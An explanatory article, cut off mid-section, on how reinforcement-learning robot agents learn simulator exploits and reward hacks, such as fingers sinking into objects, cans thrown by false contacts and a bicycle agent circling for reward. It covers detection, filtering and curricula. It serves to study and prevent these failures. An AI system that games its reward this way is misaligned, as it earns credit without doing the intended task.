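# Using training curricula to keep reinforcement-learning agents from learning simulator exploits

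## What a simulator exploit is and what a curriculum changes

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns by trial and error to favour actions that earn more of a numerical reward. Engineers mostly train robots this way in simulation, because mistakes on real hardware waste time and damage machines. A simulator exploit is a behaviour that earns reward through an error or simplification in the simulation and that would not work, or that nobody wants, outside it. For example, a simulated gripper might lift a block by sinking its fingers into it. A curriculum is a sequence of training conditions, planned in advance or chosen automatically, that the agent passes through on the way to its final task. Researchers developed curricula mainly to speed up learning, and some now also use them to keep agents from learning exploits.

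### The terms of reinforcement learning

The survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) describes a task by six components: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function p, a reward function r, a distribution of starting states and a set of terminal states. The transition function gives the probability of each next state after the agent takes a given action in a given state. The reward function assigns a number to that transition. An episode is one run from a starting state to a terminal state.

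At each time step the agent observes the state and chooses an action by its policy, the rule (usually a neural network) that maps states to actions. The return is the sum of the rewards from some time t to the end of the episode at time T:

G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + … + R_T

Many systems also discount later rewards. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. An agent usually starts with a random policy and has to explore by trying actions whose outcomes it cannot yet predict and repeating those that were followed by high return. This takes many attempts, and Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, put the number of simulator calls in the billions. A search this long reaches many states that no engineer has looked at.

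In simulation, p is software, typically a physics engine, and r is a formula that a person wrote. Either can be wrong, and the agent has no other evidence about what its designer wants.

### How a physics engine moves the world forward

A physics engine cuts time into steps of a few milliseconds. At each step it finds which shapes touch or overlap, computes the forces at those contacts, and updates velocities and positions. For a body that touches nothing this is easy. With inertia M, velocity v, motor forces τ, a term b for gravity and rotational effects, and a step of length Δt, the update is

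M v_{t+1} = M v_t + (τ − b) Δt

Contact is hard to simulate. Le Lidec and colleagues list three laws that rigid bodies in contact should obey. Under the Signorini condition, a contact force can push but not pull, touching surfaces can separate but not move into each other, and surfaces moving apart exert no force on each other. In symbols, this is 0 ≤ λ_N ⊥ c_N ≥ 0, where λ_N is the force along the contact normal, c_N is the speed of separation, and ⊥ means at least one of the two is zero. Coulomb's law limits friction to μλ_N, the friction coefficient times the normal force. Under the maximum dissipation principle, sliding friction removes as much energy as that limit allows.

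Together, the three laws give a non-convex problem that standard optimisation methods are not guaranteed to solve and that can have many or even infinitely many solutions. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026) describes two options for physics engines. They can keep the exact laws and face the non-convex problem, or they can solve a relaxed convex version that always has exactly one solution but introduces physical artifacts. Because training needs speed, engines approximate in three places.

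Physics engines such as MuJoCo, which is widely used in reinforcement-learning research, soften contact constraints so that each contact gives way slightly, somewhat as a stiff spring would. The *Computation* chapter of MuJoCo's documentation states that users cannot set this softness to zero. Genesis World, a newer engine, uses the same formulation, and its *Rigid constraint model* page says that the simulation tolerates small violations and stays stable at large time steps. The drawback is that objects in contact overlap, which *CLASH* (2026), a paper on correcting simulated collisions with real data, calls inevitable under this approach. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of robot hands and the simulators that train them, gives the resting depth of the overlap as the load on the contact times its compliance, so the stiffness setting determines the depth for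 a given load.

Researchers disagree about whether soft contact is an error. MuJoCo's developers defend it as realistic, since every material deforms and robot designers often make the contacting parts soft on purpose. Le Lidec and colleagues answer that MuJoCo derives the amount of softness from a matrix in the solver, for numerical convenience, and not from any property of the material. The two positions are compatible, because soft contact can model a real fingertip if someone has fitted it to that fingertip, but the default softness is only a guess. During training, an agent can exploit any error in that guess by pressing as hard as its motors allow.

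Engines also stop their solvers early. A common method, projected Gauss-Seidel, goes through the contacts one at a time, corrects each force while holding the others fixed, then repeats the sweep. Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, note that the engine Bullet may return an unfinished answer once it reaches a fixed number of iterations. How much this matters depends on the scene. According to MuJoCo's documentation, ten sweeps are enough for typical robot models to solve its own convex problem to a result practically indistinguishable from the exact solution. But when Le Lidec and colleagues stacked a 1,000 kg cube on a one-gram cube, the methods that handle one contact at a time ran out of iterations and produced unrealistic motion. That ratio is extreme, but a robot hand is still much heavier than most things it holds, and Abuelsamen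 lists grasping among the cases where stopping early does the most harm.

Last, the engine computes collisions on simpler shapes than the ones on the screen. The usual algorithms need convex shapes, without hollows or holes. MuJoCo replaces any non-convex mesh with its convex hull, the shape a tightly stretched skin would make around it, according to the *MuJoCo Integration* page in the documentation of Newton, another simulator that can run MuJoCo inside it. A mug becomes a solid lump with a closed top, so a finger that appears to rest on air above the mug is resting on that top in the simulation. Engineers can avoid this by cutting the object into several convex pieces beforehand, though this is also an approximation.

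### From small errors to usable ones

Overlap can have several causes at once. In engines that prevent penetration by controlling velocities, a surface still approaching another at 0.5 m/s at the end of a 4 ms step ends up 2 mm inside it. Soft contacts let surfaces rest partly inside each other, and a solver that stops before it converges leaves further overlap. Abuelsamen found no study that measured which of these contributes most in a grasp. The convex relaxation that MuJoCo and the robotics simulator Drake use can also produce the opposite error, in which surfaces exert force on each other without touching. A sliding contact can carry force across a gap of about Δt · μ · v, where Δt is the time step, μ is the friction coefficient and v is the sliding speed. With a 4 ms step, a friction coefficient of 0.5 and a speed of 0.5 m/s, that gap is about 1 mm.

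Spurious impulses arise when a physics engine separates overlapping bodies. The bodies move apart faster when the engine corrects the overlap in less time. PhysX, which several of the most popular robot simulators use, separates them within the step, up to a maximum speed that the user can set. MuJoCo spreads the correction over several steps. Removing 20 mm of overlap in a single 4-millisecond step implies a speed of 5 m/s, with energy that no motor supplied. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced cans flying out of baskets to this kind of correction.

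Sticking is less well understood. The same paper shows objects hanging from a gripper that had already opened, and reports no fix. Le Lidec and colleagues describe a related problem in solvers that handle one contact at a time, which can return internal forces that squeeze or stretch an object at rest without moving it. These forces don't help a policy whose reward depends only on motion, but a policy that is rewarded for contact force or reads simulated force sensors would be exposed to them.

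Simulator errors that occur at random make about as many attempts fail as succeed, or more. Training makes the helpful errors more frequent, because when an error raises the return, the learning algorithm makes the actions that preceded it more likely. Suppose a robot is learning to push a peg into a tight hole, and the simulator's soft contact model occasionally lets the peg slide in at an angle at which a real one would jam. Those attempts succeed, so training favours policies that tilt the peg.

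The clearest measure of how far such a policy can drift from reality comes from a simulator that is itself a neural network. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes models of a four-legged robot that predicted held-out recordings accurately. None of the 10,000 recorded rows showed a fall, so the models almost never predicted one, and training led policies into the states where that error mattered. The policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes simulated by the models, but in all 80 episodes run in physics. A hand-written physics engine has different errors, so these numbers do not carry over to it, but training can lead a policy into those errors in the same way.

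### Three faults that look alike

If a robot twitches in place while its return stays flat or rises, any of three faults may be the cause, and each has a different remedy.

Some exploits rely on errors in the simulator's physics. In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), a study of a robotic fish, a policy with direct control of the tail commanded a rapid oscillation that the real motor does not reproduce. The simulator's simple water model holds only for moderate swimming motions, and outside that range it did not account for how real water would respond. This is the researchers' interpretation, which they qualify because they never ran that policy on the physical robot.

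*The reward is wrong.* In 1998, researchers at the Niels Bohr Institute trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, collecting reward each time it approached the goal. This did not require an error in the simulated physics, because an agent riding a real bicycle under the same reward would also have an incentive to circle.

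Training can stop too soon at a local optimum, a behaviour that no small change improves although a better one exists. Suppose a legged robot earns 1 point per metre and loses points for the energy it uses. A good walker covers 10 metres, loses 3 points and ends with 7. A robot that stands still ends with 0. A beginner staggers half a metre, loses 2 points and ends with −1.5. Every small change from standing still lowers the return, so the policy keeps standing still, although walking well would score far more. Abuelsamen reports a real case from RotateIt, a method for turning objects in a robot hand, where a penalty on unwanted rotation, applied from the start of training, taught the policy only to hold the object still.

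Comparing returns distinguishes the last fault from the other two. Standing still earns less than the intended behaviour under the same reward and physics, so a better search would move away from it. The bicycle's circles earn more than the direct route, and according to the fish study the oscillation also earns more than the intended behaviour, so better search makes these two faults worse. Whether the fault lies in the physics or the reward depends on whether the behaviour would still earn its reward in the real world. The circles would, but the oscillation would not because the motor cannot produce it.

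The literature uses these terms loosely, but they can be defined to match the same distinctions. Reward hacking is earning high reward without doing the intended task, and the bicycle and the fish are both examples. A simulator exploit is reward hacking that relies on a fault in the simulated world, which is true of the fish but not the bicycle. The motionless robot is not reward hacking because it earns little reward, though people who watch only the video often group it with the other two.

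### What a curriculum can stage

Narvekar and colleagues define a curriculum as a directed graph without cycles. Each node holds a set of experience, an arrow from one node to another means the agent trains on the first before the second, and every path ends at a single node, the target task. Most practical curricula are simpler. They are a sequence of stages, each a period of training with fixed settings, and a test called the gate decides when the agent moves on. The idea is older than its use in machines. Animal trainers call it shaping, and chess teachers start children on a 5×5 board with only pawns.

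A designer can change the reward function, one of the six components above, from stage to stage. Robot rewards often combine a task reward for completing the task with behaviour rewards for how the robot does it, such as moving smoothly or using little energy. RotateIt solved its problem by starting the rotation penalty at zero and raising it gradually.

A designer can also change the transition function, which is the simulator's physics. ManipTrans, a method for copying human hand movements, starts training with no gravity and high friction, then returns both to normal as training proceeds. Because the early physics is deliberately unrealistic, an agent could learn an exploit that the final physics does not allow.

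A curriculum can change tasks and starting states without changing the physics or the reward formula. DexPBT, another method for robot hands, tightens the success tolerance from 0.075 to 0.01 in small steps. DemoStart gives a single reward at the end of a successful episode and relies on a curriculum of starting states taken from demonstrations. In some of these states, most of the task is already done.

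Finally, the designer can let an algorithm choose the tasks. Domain randomisation varies the simulator's parameters during training. Abuelsamen describes a form of it that widens each parameter's range when the policy does well at the edge of that range and narrows it when the policy does badly. Agents that play against each other, as in hide-and-seek, set each other's tasks.

A curriculum of any of these types changes what the agent has experienced and what it can already do when it reaches the target task. If the target task keeps its faulty physics or reward, the exploit still yields reward. The agent may arrive with a good behaviour that it has no immediate reason to abandon, but this protects less well than correcting the simulator. A curriculum is more likely to help when the problem is a local optimum, because the intended behaviour already yields more reward and the agent only needs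 a way to reach it.

### Two purposes, two standards of success

Narvekar and colleagues state the purpose of a curriculum as "to accelerate or improve learning", and the field measures this by comparing an agent that trained on earlier tasks with one that began directly on the target task. *Time to threshold* is how much sooner the curriculum agent reaches a chosen return. *Jumpstart* is how much higher its return is when it first meets the target task. *Asymptotic performance* is the return after learning has settled, and the *total reward ratio* compares the total reward each agent collected up to a fixed stopping point. A strict comparison also counts the time the curriculum agent spent training on earlier tasks.

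All four measures rely on the assumption that return on the target task is worth maximizing, which is false when an exploit exists. An agent that finds the exploit early crosses the threshold early and counts as a fast learner, and a curriculum that leads straight to the exploit scores very well on all four.

A curriculum meant to prevent exploits needs a different test. Under the final, unstaged conditions, an agent trained with the curriculum must use the exploit less often than one given the same amount of training without stages, so someone has to define the exploit and count how often it occurs. The agent must also still do the intended task, because a policy that does nothing would avoid the exploit too. Slower learning can be acceptable, which it could hardly be under the older purpose.

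Few studies report that count. In research on robot hands, an obvious exploit is to let the finger and object overlap. Abuelsamen examined 21 methods for turning an object in the hand and found none whose reward penalises this overlap. None of the papers in the wider survey reports how deep a fingertip sinks into an object while gripping it. The survey also cites two methods whose developers tested the effect of removing parts of the curriculum. One policy learned only to hold the object still, and the other failed completely. Both results are good evidence that staging can enable an agent to learn a task it otherwise would not, but neither experiment included a count of exploits.

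## Finding and measuring an exploit, and repairing the simulator where possible

To count an exploit, an engineer needs a definition that a program can apply to every episode, and usually has to see the behaviour before writing one. It makes sense to start by watching replays, which takes the least effort, and then to log physical quantities that the reward ignores, rerun the behaviour under different physics, and recount successes after excluding those that relied on impossible physics. If these checks reveal a fault in the simulator, the engineer can often repair it, or keep the affected episodes out of training, before considering a curriculum.

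### Watching and logging

The replays should include the episodes with the highest returns, since training makes those behaviours more common. Exploits such as the bicycle's circles are obvious on video, but contact errors are harder to see. In the benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues audited, one error threw a can out of a basket. The error lasted one physics step, between two camera frames, so the video showed the can in flight but not what launched it. Abuelsamen reprints images of two-handed grasps that look sound at normal size, and only an enlargement shows a finger inside the object or the other hand. It helps to slow the replay down, zoom in on the contacts and draw the engine's collision shapes.

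The simulation must be logged at every physics step, because one action of the policy can span tens of steps. Zhou and colleagues record the motor commands before each step, then the position and velocity of every body and the impulse and overlap depth for each pair in contact after it. For robot hands, Abuelsamen proposes reporting the maximum and mean overlap in each episode, and the share of frames with more than 2 mm of overlap, over 100 simulated episodes. The code that computes these numbers should not be used in the reward or the termination rule, because a policy trained on a measure learns to satisfy that measure. The 2 mm limit is a convention. Recorded human grasps in the GRAB dataset overlap by 3.25 mm on average under a similar measurement, so it is safer to compare a policy's overlap depths with those of a behaviour the engineer already trusts, such as a scripted demonstration.

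The result also depends on which shapes the program measures. D-Grasp, a method for training simulated hands, reports no overlap inside its simulator, which uses simplified meshes. Its published overlap figure comes from a single frame measured again on detailed meshes. Logging the overlap for both kinds of mesh helps locate a fault. If only the detailed meshes overlap, the collision shapes are too crude. If the engine reports an overlap between parts that are well apart, its collision detection has failed.

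Recording the same log for policies saved during training shows when the exploit appeared. The exploit onset is the training step at which the exploit's frequency reaches a stated threshold, such as 10% of episodes.

### Rerunning the behaviour under different physics

A behaviour that depends on a simulator error should change when the error changes. The easiest setting to vary is the time step. In engines that control velocities, a smaller step leaves less overlap when surfaces approach each other, so a behaviour that relies on this overlap should weaken. A smaller step would not remove the overlap of resting soft contacts or fix errors in the collision shapes. It can even make things worse, because an engine that removes a false overlap within one step must separate the bodies twice as fast when the step is half as long, unless the user has capped the speed.

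The rerun should differ from the original only in the setting under test, but Zhou and colleagues found that PhysX cannot restore a saved state exactly once bodies are touching. Restored trajectories diverged by millimetres to centimetres, so the team rebuilds each episode from its random seed and applies the recorded motor commands from the first step, which reproduces the episode bit for bit. They can then change one parameter just before the suspect event.

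Running the behaviour in another engine is a more demanding test. Abuelsamen describes two-handed grasps from the BimanGrasp method that succeeded 54% of the time in the Isaac Gym simulator. When another team ran the same grasps in MuJoCo, the success rate was half as high and the overlap exceeded a centimetre. That team also used a lower friction coefficient, so the drop cannot be attributed to the engine alone.

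A trusted policy can serve as a control when new policies are tested in a second physics engine. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* describes a MuJoCo model of the four-legged robot ANYmal D in which an existing walking policy had to work before new ones were tested. That policy fell in 1 of 80 episodes, so the change of engine was unlikely to be the reason other policies fell. The test should run the policy itself in the second engine rather than replay its recorded actions, because a recording can't react to what happens. When recorded joint commands were replayed in the ANYmal model, the robot's motion drifted so far within two seconds that predicting no movement was more accurate, although the trusted policy walked well in the same model.

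### Counting only credible successes

An ordinary success test measures only the outcome, not how the robot reached it. Abuelsamen cites a handover experiment whose 94% success rate includes episodes in which the simulator failed to resolve a collision and the object passed through the giver's hand. D-Grasp notes that deep overlap between the hand and the object can raise the success rate, because an object entangled in the hand's mesh cannot fall.

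One remedy is to add a physical condition to the success test. BimanGrasp counts a grasp only if it holds for two seconds with less than 1.5 mm of total overlap. Researchers should report the success rate with and without the condition, since the difference shows how many successes relied on doubtful physics.

### IndustReal's filter for unreliable episodes

*IndustReal* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) builds a condition of this kind into training. It trains a robot arm in simulation to assemble parts, including pegs that fit their holes with 0.5 to 0.6 mm to spare. Standard methods were enough for picking up and placing parts, but they succeeded at insertion only about 12% of the time. One of the three techniques the team added, the simulation-aware policy update, targets interpenetration, in which simulated solids overlap in ways that real ones cannot.

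For each episode, a program samples 1,000 points on and inside the plug, the part that goes in, and finds those that lie inside the solid material of the socket. It measures how far each of these is from the nearest socket surface. The largest distance is the maximum interpenetration depth, d. If d exceeds 1 mm, the learning algorithm ignores the episode's return. Otherwise it multiplies the return G by a weight that falls as d grows:

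G′ = G · (1 − tanh(d/ε))

Tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so an episode without overlap keeps its full return, and the constant ε sets how quickly the weight falls as overlap grows. If ε were 1 mm, an overlap of 0.2 mm would keep 80% of the return and an overlap of 0.9 mm would keep 28%. Returns must be positive for this formula to work, because multiplying a negative return by a small weight brings it closer to zero, which would reward overlap. The sampled depth can also be smaller than the true depth, because the deepest point of the plug may lie between samples.

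To test the update, Tang and colleagues trained insertion policies with the filter alone, the weight alone, both, or neither. They ran each policy for 1,000 trials on each of five random seeds and counted successes under depth limits from 0.5 to 2 mm and with no limit. Policies trained with neither part or only one succeeded in at most 40% of trials, both under the strictest limit and with no limit. Policies trained with both parts succeeded in 84.9% to 87.6% of trials at every limit.

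All four versions also used IndustReal's other two techniques, one of which is a curriculum, so the curriculum did not get past 40% without the full interpenetration check. It is less clear that the update cured an exploit, because a policy that had mastered one should succeed often when every success is counted, and none of the three weaker versions did. The result is better evidence that episodes with bad contacts harm learning. The strict count also used the same depth measure as the training, which breaks Abuelsamen's rule about independent code. The trials on a real robot, with 83% to 99% success over 600 attempts, are independent of that measure, but they test the whole system.

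The update changes the reward signal, but it is not a curriculum because it applies the same rule in every episode and does not change the task, the physics or the starting states.

The method is still available in IsaacGymEnvs, a set of training tasks from the chip maker NVIDIA, where Abuelsamen found the depth calculation and the 1 mm filter. In *AutoMate*, a follow-up by many of the same researchers, Tang, Akinola and colleagues (2024) say they mainly apply IndustReal's methods for moving policies to real robots, and they list the interpenetration penalty among those methods.

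*AutoMate* also repaired its parts before training, because most of the digital models in the source collection overlapped when fully assembled. For each of 100 pairs, the team placed the plug in its final position, measured the distance from every vertex of its mesh to the socket, and moved the vertices to leave a 0.5 mm gap all round. Without this repair, the parts would interpenetrate even in the correct final position. A strict filter would then reject correct assemblies, and changing the order of training could not fix this.

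### Tracing a false contact to its source

The October 2026 audit by Zhou and colleagues traces an error from the video to the line of code that caused it. The audit covers benchmark evaluations of trained policies, so the errors it found are accidents rather than exploits learned in training, but the same procedure would work for either.

The SimuGuard tool looks for objects that start moving at a contact without a plausible physical cause. It flags an object that touched something within the last 40 ms, is moving faster than 0.5 m/s, gained at least 0.35 m/s in a single 4 ms step, and then travels at least 4 cm. SimuGuard drops the event if gravity could explain the motion, which it checks by comparing the object's peak speed with the free-fall speed √(2gΔz), where g is gravitational acceleration and Δz is the height the object fell. It also drops the event if the robot was pushing the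 object indirectly, as when it slides a basket with bread inside across the floor.

The team calls what remains a contact artefact. In the benchmark RoboTwin, these artefacts were concentrated in five tasks that involve putting objects into thin-walled containers. A robot model called LingBot-VA failed 44 times on these tasks, and 40 of those failures contained an artefact. On the other 45 tasks, 12 of 146 failures contained one.

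When the can flew out of the basket, PhysX typically reported that the can was 21.5 mm inside the basket wall, although it had moved less than 1 mm in that step. The contact was false, since in the episodes the team traced, the pieces reported as colliding were typically 15 mm apart when the step began. The error arose because PhysX 5.3.1 treats very small triangles as having no area when it computes distances, and some pieces of a thin wall fall below its threshold. The team fed the recorded positions to the collision code outside the simulator, which reproduced all 20 false contacts they had traced. With the smaller threshold from PhysX 5.4.0, the code returned none of them, and four real contacts kept their depth.

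To compare engines, the team placed the can, without a robot, at 300 positions inside the basket and let each engine remove the overlap. They counted the can as thrown if it reached at least 1 m/s and ended at least 4 cm away.

| Engine and setting | Can thrown | Exit speed | Time to remove the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, benchmark settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s | 2.6 ms |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 m/s | 1.4 ms |
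| PhysX, separation speed capped at 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s | 16.5 ms |
| PhysX, separation speed capped at 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s | 169 ms |
| MuJoCo, default | 5% | 0.56 m/s | 38.6 ms |
| MuJoCo, faster correction | 42% | 1.99 m/s | 10.6 ms |

The settings matter about as much as the choice of engine. Bullet, a third engine, pushed the can out of a 20 mm overlap at about 1 m/s by default and at about 10 m/s with stronger error correction. Adding solver iterations, which an engineer might try first, nearly doubled the can's exit speed in PhysX, presumably because the solver enforced the nonexistent contact more thoroughly.

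Capping the separation speed throughout an episode slows the ejections but changes the task. On one basket task with few artefacts, the cap reduced LingBot-VA's success rate from 90% to 50%. Correcting the threshold worked much better. In new runs on the five container tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes, up from 89, and episodes with an artefact fell from 12 to none. On 39 other tasks, successes barely changed, from 721 to 719 in 780 episodes, so there is no sign that the correction made the benchmark easier in general.

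Dropping the flagged episodes would have been simpler, but it can inflate a policy's score. LingBot-VA originally scored 83.1% on the five tasks. Dropping every episode with an artefact raised its score to 98.0%, which is fair only if those episodes were no harder than the rest. Replaying those episodes with the separation speed capped around the artefact gave 87.3%.

For exploits, the successes matter more than the failures, because training would reinforce the successes. Nineteen of LingBot-VA's successes on the five tasks contained an artefact, and ten of those nineteen failed when the team replayed them with the cap.

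A person still needs to check SimuGuard's flags. Engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged events on the can task physically implausible, but on two other benchmarks, only 26% (RoboLab) and 30% (RoboDojo) of the flags they checked were correct. If the detector were used as an automatic training filter on those two benchmarks, it would discard many sound episodes.

### Simulators learned from data

A learned simulator has no threshold to correct. In the ANYmal D experiments in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, the simulators learned from recordings that contained no falls, and the policies trained in them fell in every physics episode. The imagined returns were misleading. The failing policies earned between 3.79 and 5.13, while a policy trained in the original developers' released model earned 2.07 and fell in only 10% of its physics episodes.

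The failing policies had moved far from the recorded data. In simulation, their states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the data than those of the developers' own walking policy. The figure for the policy trained in the released model was 1.9 times. Even when given the true history just before a real fall, the simulators predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases.

A common defence is to train several networks and lower the reward where their predictions disagree, which should keep the policy in familiar states. Of two policies trained this way on the same recordings, one stood still and the other fell in every episode. In another simulator, trained on 6 million physics transitions, the penalty outweighed any reward for walking, and the policy learned to end imagined episodes sooner, which cut their length from 228 steps to 1.

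Better short-term prediction did not solve the problem either. All 18 fine-tuned copies of the released model that were tested, each trained further on data from the MuJoCo model, predicted one and eight steps ahead more accurately than the original, yet 13 gave failing policies. Running the trusted walking policy inside each simulator to see whether it still walked ranked the simulators better than their eight-step error did. This check cannot rule out exploits, because the trusted policy does not visit the states in which a bad policy falls.

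Return in the physics model also proved inadequate as the only measure of success. In an earlier comparison of nine simulators, policies from the two most damaged ones stood still and never fell, and those simulators ranked third and fourth on return. A score for following the commanded speed was then added. All these results are for one robot with one gait, using simulated data and no hardware tests.

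### Training the simulator against the policy

If training will search for a learned simulator's errors, the simulator's designers can run the search first. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, treat this as a game between two players. One player chooses a policy π for which the simulator gives the most misleading return, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce that error:

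min over M̂, max over π, of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|

Here M is the real environment, M̂ is the simulator, and V_π is the expected discounted return of policy π in each. Searching over all policies takes a lot of computation, so the method trains a separate agent in the real environment and rewards it for reaching states where the simulator predicts the next step badly. The simulator then trains on the data this agent collects, and the two steps repeat. Dann and colleagues call the agent's task the Error-MDP. They prove that the largest gap in return between M and M̂ cannot exceed a constant times the most prediction error that any policy can accumulate. This is only an upper bound, so the agent can find large errors that would not inflate any policy's return.

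In five control tasks, the initial data under-represented abrupt events such as ground contact. The method cut prediction error in the regions where these events occur by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with ordinary training on the same data. On the pendulum task, the average error rose while the error in these regions fell by more than half, which is a reasonable trade-off if a policy would exploit them.

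Dann and colleagues also trained new policies entirely inside the finished simulators. These policies came close to the best possible return in the real environment on all four tasks. Policies trained in a conventionally learned simulator, whose data came from an agent seeking task reward, failed on three. The "real" environment in these tests was itself a simulator, MuJoCo, and learning each simulator took a million steps there. On hardware, a robot would have to seek out the situations its model predicts least accurately, which could be slow and damaging. The guarantees also hold only if the collected data cover the states that an exploiting policy would visit.

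### When to repair or filter before using a curriculum

Repair should come first when the fault's cause can be found and corrected, such as a collision threshold or an overlapping mesh. After the repair, the exploit should disappear while performance on unaffected tasks stays the same. Repair is unavoidable when the goal requires impossible physics, as with *AutoMate*'s original parts. Starting states need the same inspection before they go into a curriculum. In LIBERO, another robot benchmark, Zhou and colleagues found that 650 of 2,000 stored starting states put objects inside the floor or table, by up to 37.7 mm. This barely affected the scores there, because the objects settled before the policy acted.

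Filtering suits faults caused by the engine's approximations, provided that a program can measure them in each episode and enough episodes pass the filter. If nearly every early attempt exceeds the limit, the agent has almost nothing to learn from. Starting it in easier states may then produce the credible successes it needs, so a filter and a curriculum can be used together, as they were in IndustReal.

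A curriculum is the first choice when the checks find no fault in the physics or the reward and the agent is stuck in a local optimum. It is also worth trying when the engineer can neither repair a fault nor detect it reliably, though the exploit will still earn reward at the end of training. After any repair, the engineer should train a new policy and run the checks on it, because even if the old policy's exploit no longer works in the corrected simulator, a new policy may find another.

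## Working out whether the order of training can help

Whether a curriculum can keep an agent away from an exploit depends mainly on whether the exploit has a higher return than the intended behaviour under the final training conditions. If its return is lower, the exploit is a local optimum, and an agent that has already learned the intended behaviour gains nothing by switching. If its return is higher, training that keeps raising the return eventually leads to the exploit. The order of training can then only delay the exploit or make the agent unlikely to discover it before training ends.

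### Comparing the two returns

An engineer who can detect the exploit can estimate its return by averaging over the episodes that contain it. The return of the intended behaviour is harder to estimate because the agent may never have produced that behaviour. The engineer can instead use a scripted demonstration, or a policy trained in a version of the simulator where the exploit does not work, but has to score either one under the final reward and physics.

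If the learning algorithm discounts later rewards, the comparison must discount them too. Suppose an exploit gives a reward of 0.5 at step 10 and the intended behaviour gives 1 at step 100. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the exploit is worth 0.45 at the start of the episode and the intended behaviour only 0.37. The exploit can also yield more on average while the agent is unreliable at the intended task. An agent that completes a task worth 1 in 40% of its attempts averages 0.4, which is less than an exploit that gives 0.5 every time, although completing the task every time would yield more than the exploit.

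Even if the intended behaviour is the best possible policy under the reward, an agent can settle on a lower-reward exploit simply because it is easier to find. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) notes that designers cannot assume that an agent will find the optimal policy.

### A worked example

Imagine an agent that chooses among whole behaviours rather than single movements. Each behaviour a has a score θ_a, called its logit, and a softmax policy turns these scores into probabilities:

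p_a = exp(θ_a) / Σ_b exp(θ_b)

Policy-gradient methods adjust the logits in the direction that raises the expected return fastest. As Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, show, each logit then changes in proportion to

p_a (R_a − V)

where R_a is the return of the behaviour and V is the average return of the current policy. The difference R_a − V, called the advantage, is positive for behaviours that do better than average. The factor p_a means that a behaviour the agent rarely tries has little effect on training, however good it is.

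Suppose the agent initially tries an exploit with probability p = 0.01 and the intended skill with p = 0.0001. The exploit returns 0.5, the skill returns 1, and everything else returns 0, so the expected return V is 0.0051. The exploit's logit grows about 50 times faster than the skill's, because the agent tries the exploit 100 times as often and it returns half as much.

Now suppose training starts with a stage in which the exploit cannot earn reward, perhaps because the engineer has changed the physics it relies on, and the agent leaves this stage using the skill with probability 0.9 and the exploit still with probability 0.01. When the exploit starts to earn 0.5 again, the average return is 0.905, and the exploit's logit falls because the exploit now earns less than average. If the exploit earns 1.5 instead, its logit rises, and the agent eventually uses it almost every time.

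| Situation | V | Change in exploit's logit | Change in skill's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No first stage, exploit returns 0.5 | 0.0051 | +0.005 | +0.0001 |
| After first stage, exploit returns 0.5 | 0.905 | −0.004 | +0.086 |
| After first stage, exploit returns 1.5 | 0.915 | +0.006 | +0.077 |

The changes in the table are per unit of learning rate.

For the exploit that earns less reward than the skill, the first stage can be much less thorough. Whenever the skill is at least as common as the exploit, the skill's logit grows faster, because its advantage is larger and its probability is at least as large. Raising the skill from 0.01% to 1% of attempts would be enough if every update used the exact average return. Real updates use a limited sample of episodes, so a designer needs some margin.

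### How long a trap lasts

In principle, an agent can abandon an exploit without help if another behaviour earns more reward. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) shows that exact softmax policy gradient always converges to the highest-reward action when the policy has a separate logit for every action, but this can take a very long time. In the paper's example, three actions give rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When their starting probabilities were 1%, 5% and 94% respectively, the policy moved towards the second-best action and needed more than 7,000 updates to escape. When the best action started at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the policy converged quickly. The runs differed only in the starting policy, which is what an earlier training stage supplies.

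Failures are what hold the policy in the trap. As long as some attempts still fail, they pull the average return below what the second-best action pays. That action then has a positive advantage, and because it is common, its logit grows quickly. Close to the trap, the best action gains on the second-best only when

p_best / p_worst ≥ (R_middle − R_worst) / (2 (R_best − R_middle))

In the worked example without a first stage, the right-hand side is 0.5, so the skill must become at least half as common as all failures combined. At the start, failures are about 9,900 times as common as the skill.

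The same condition applies to the exploit with a reward of 1.5. The exploit now has the highest reward, the skill has the middle one, and the threshold is 1. At the start of the final stage, the exploit accounts for 1% of attempts and failures for 9%, so the skill's logit grows faster than the exploit's, though both rise. If the failures share one logit, the exploit falls to about 0.4% of attempts in a numerical calculation before it recovers and takes over. An engineer who checked soon after the change of stage would see the exploit becoming rarer and might wrongly conclude that the curriculum had removed it.

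In larger problems, a trap can last longer than any training run. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) proves that this can happen even when the agent begins with all actions equally likely, starts its episodes evenly across the states, and computes every update exactly. The proof uses specially constructed problems, so it doesn't show how common such traps are.

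A different learning rule can also shorten the time an agent takes to escape a trap. Mei and Osband's method gives less weight to updates from actions that did worse than average, especially rare actions, because these updates strengthen the trap. They varied the gap between the two best actions from 0.5 to 0.01. As the gap narrowed, the escape time grew roughly in proportion to 1/gap with their method, and faster than that with ordinary policy gradient. If an exploit earns less reward than the intended skill, this might make a curriculum unnecessary, but if the exploit earns more, the intended skill is the trap, and the agent would reach the exploit sooner.

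### The discovery budget

A better-paid exploit can influence training only after the agent has tried it. If each episode independently has a probability p of containing the exploit, the chance of at least one occurrence in N episodes is

1 − (1 − p)^N

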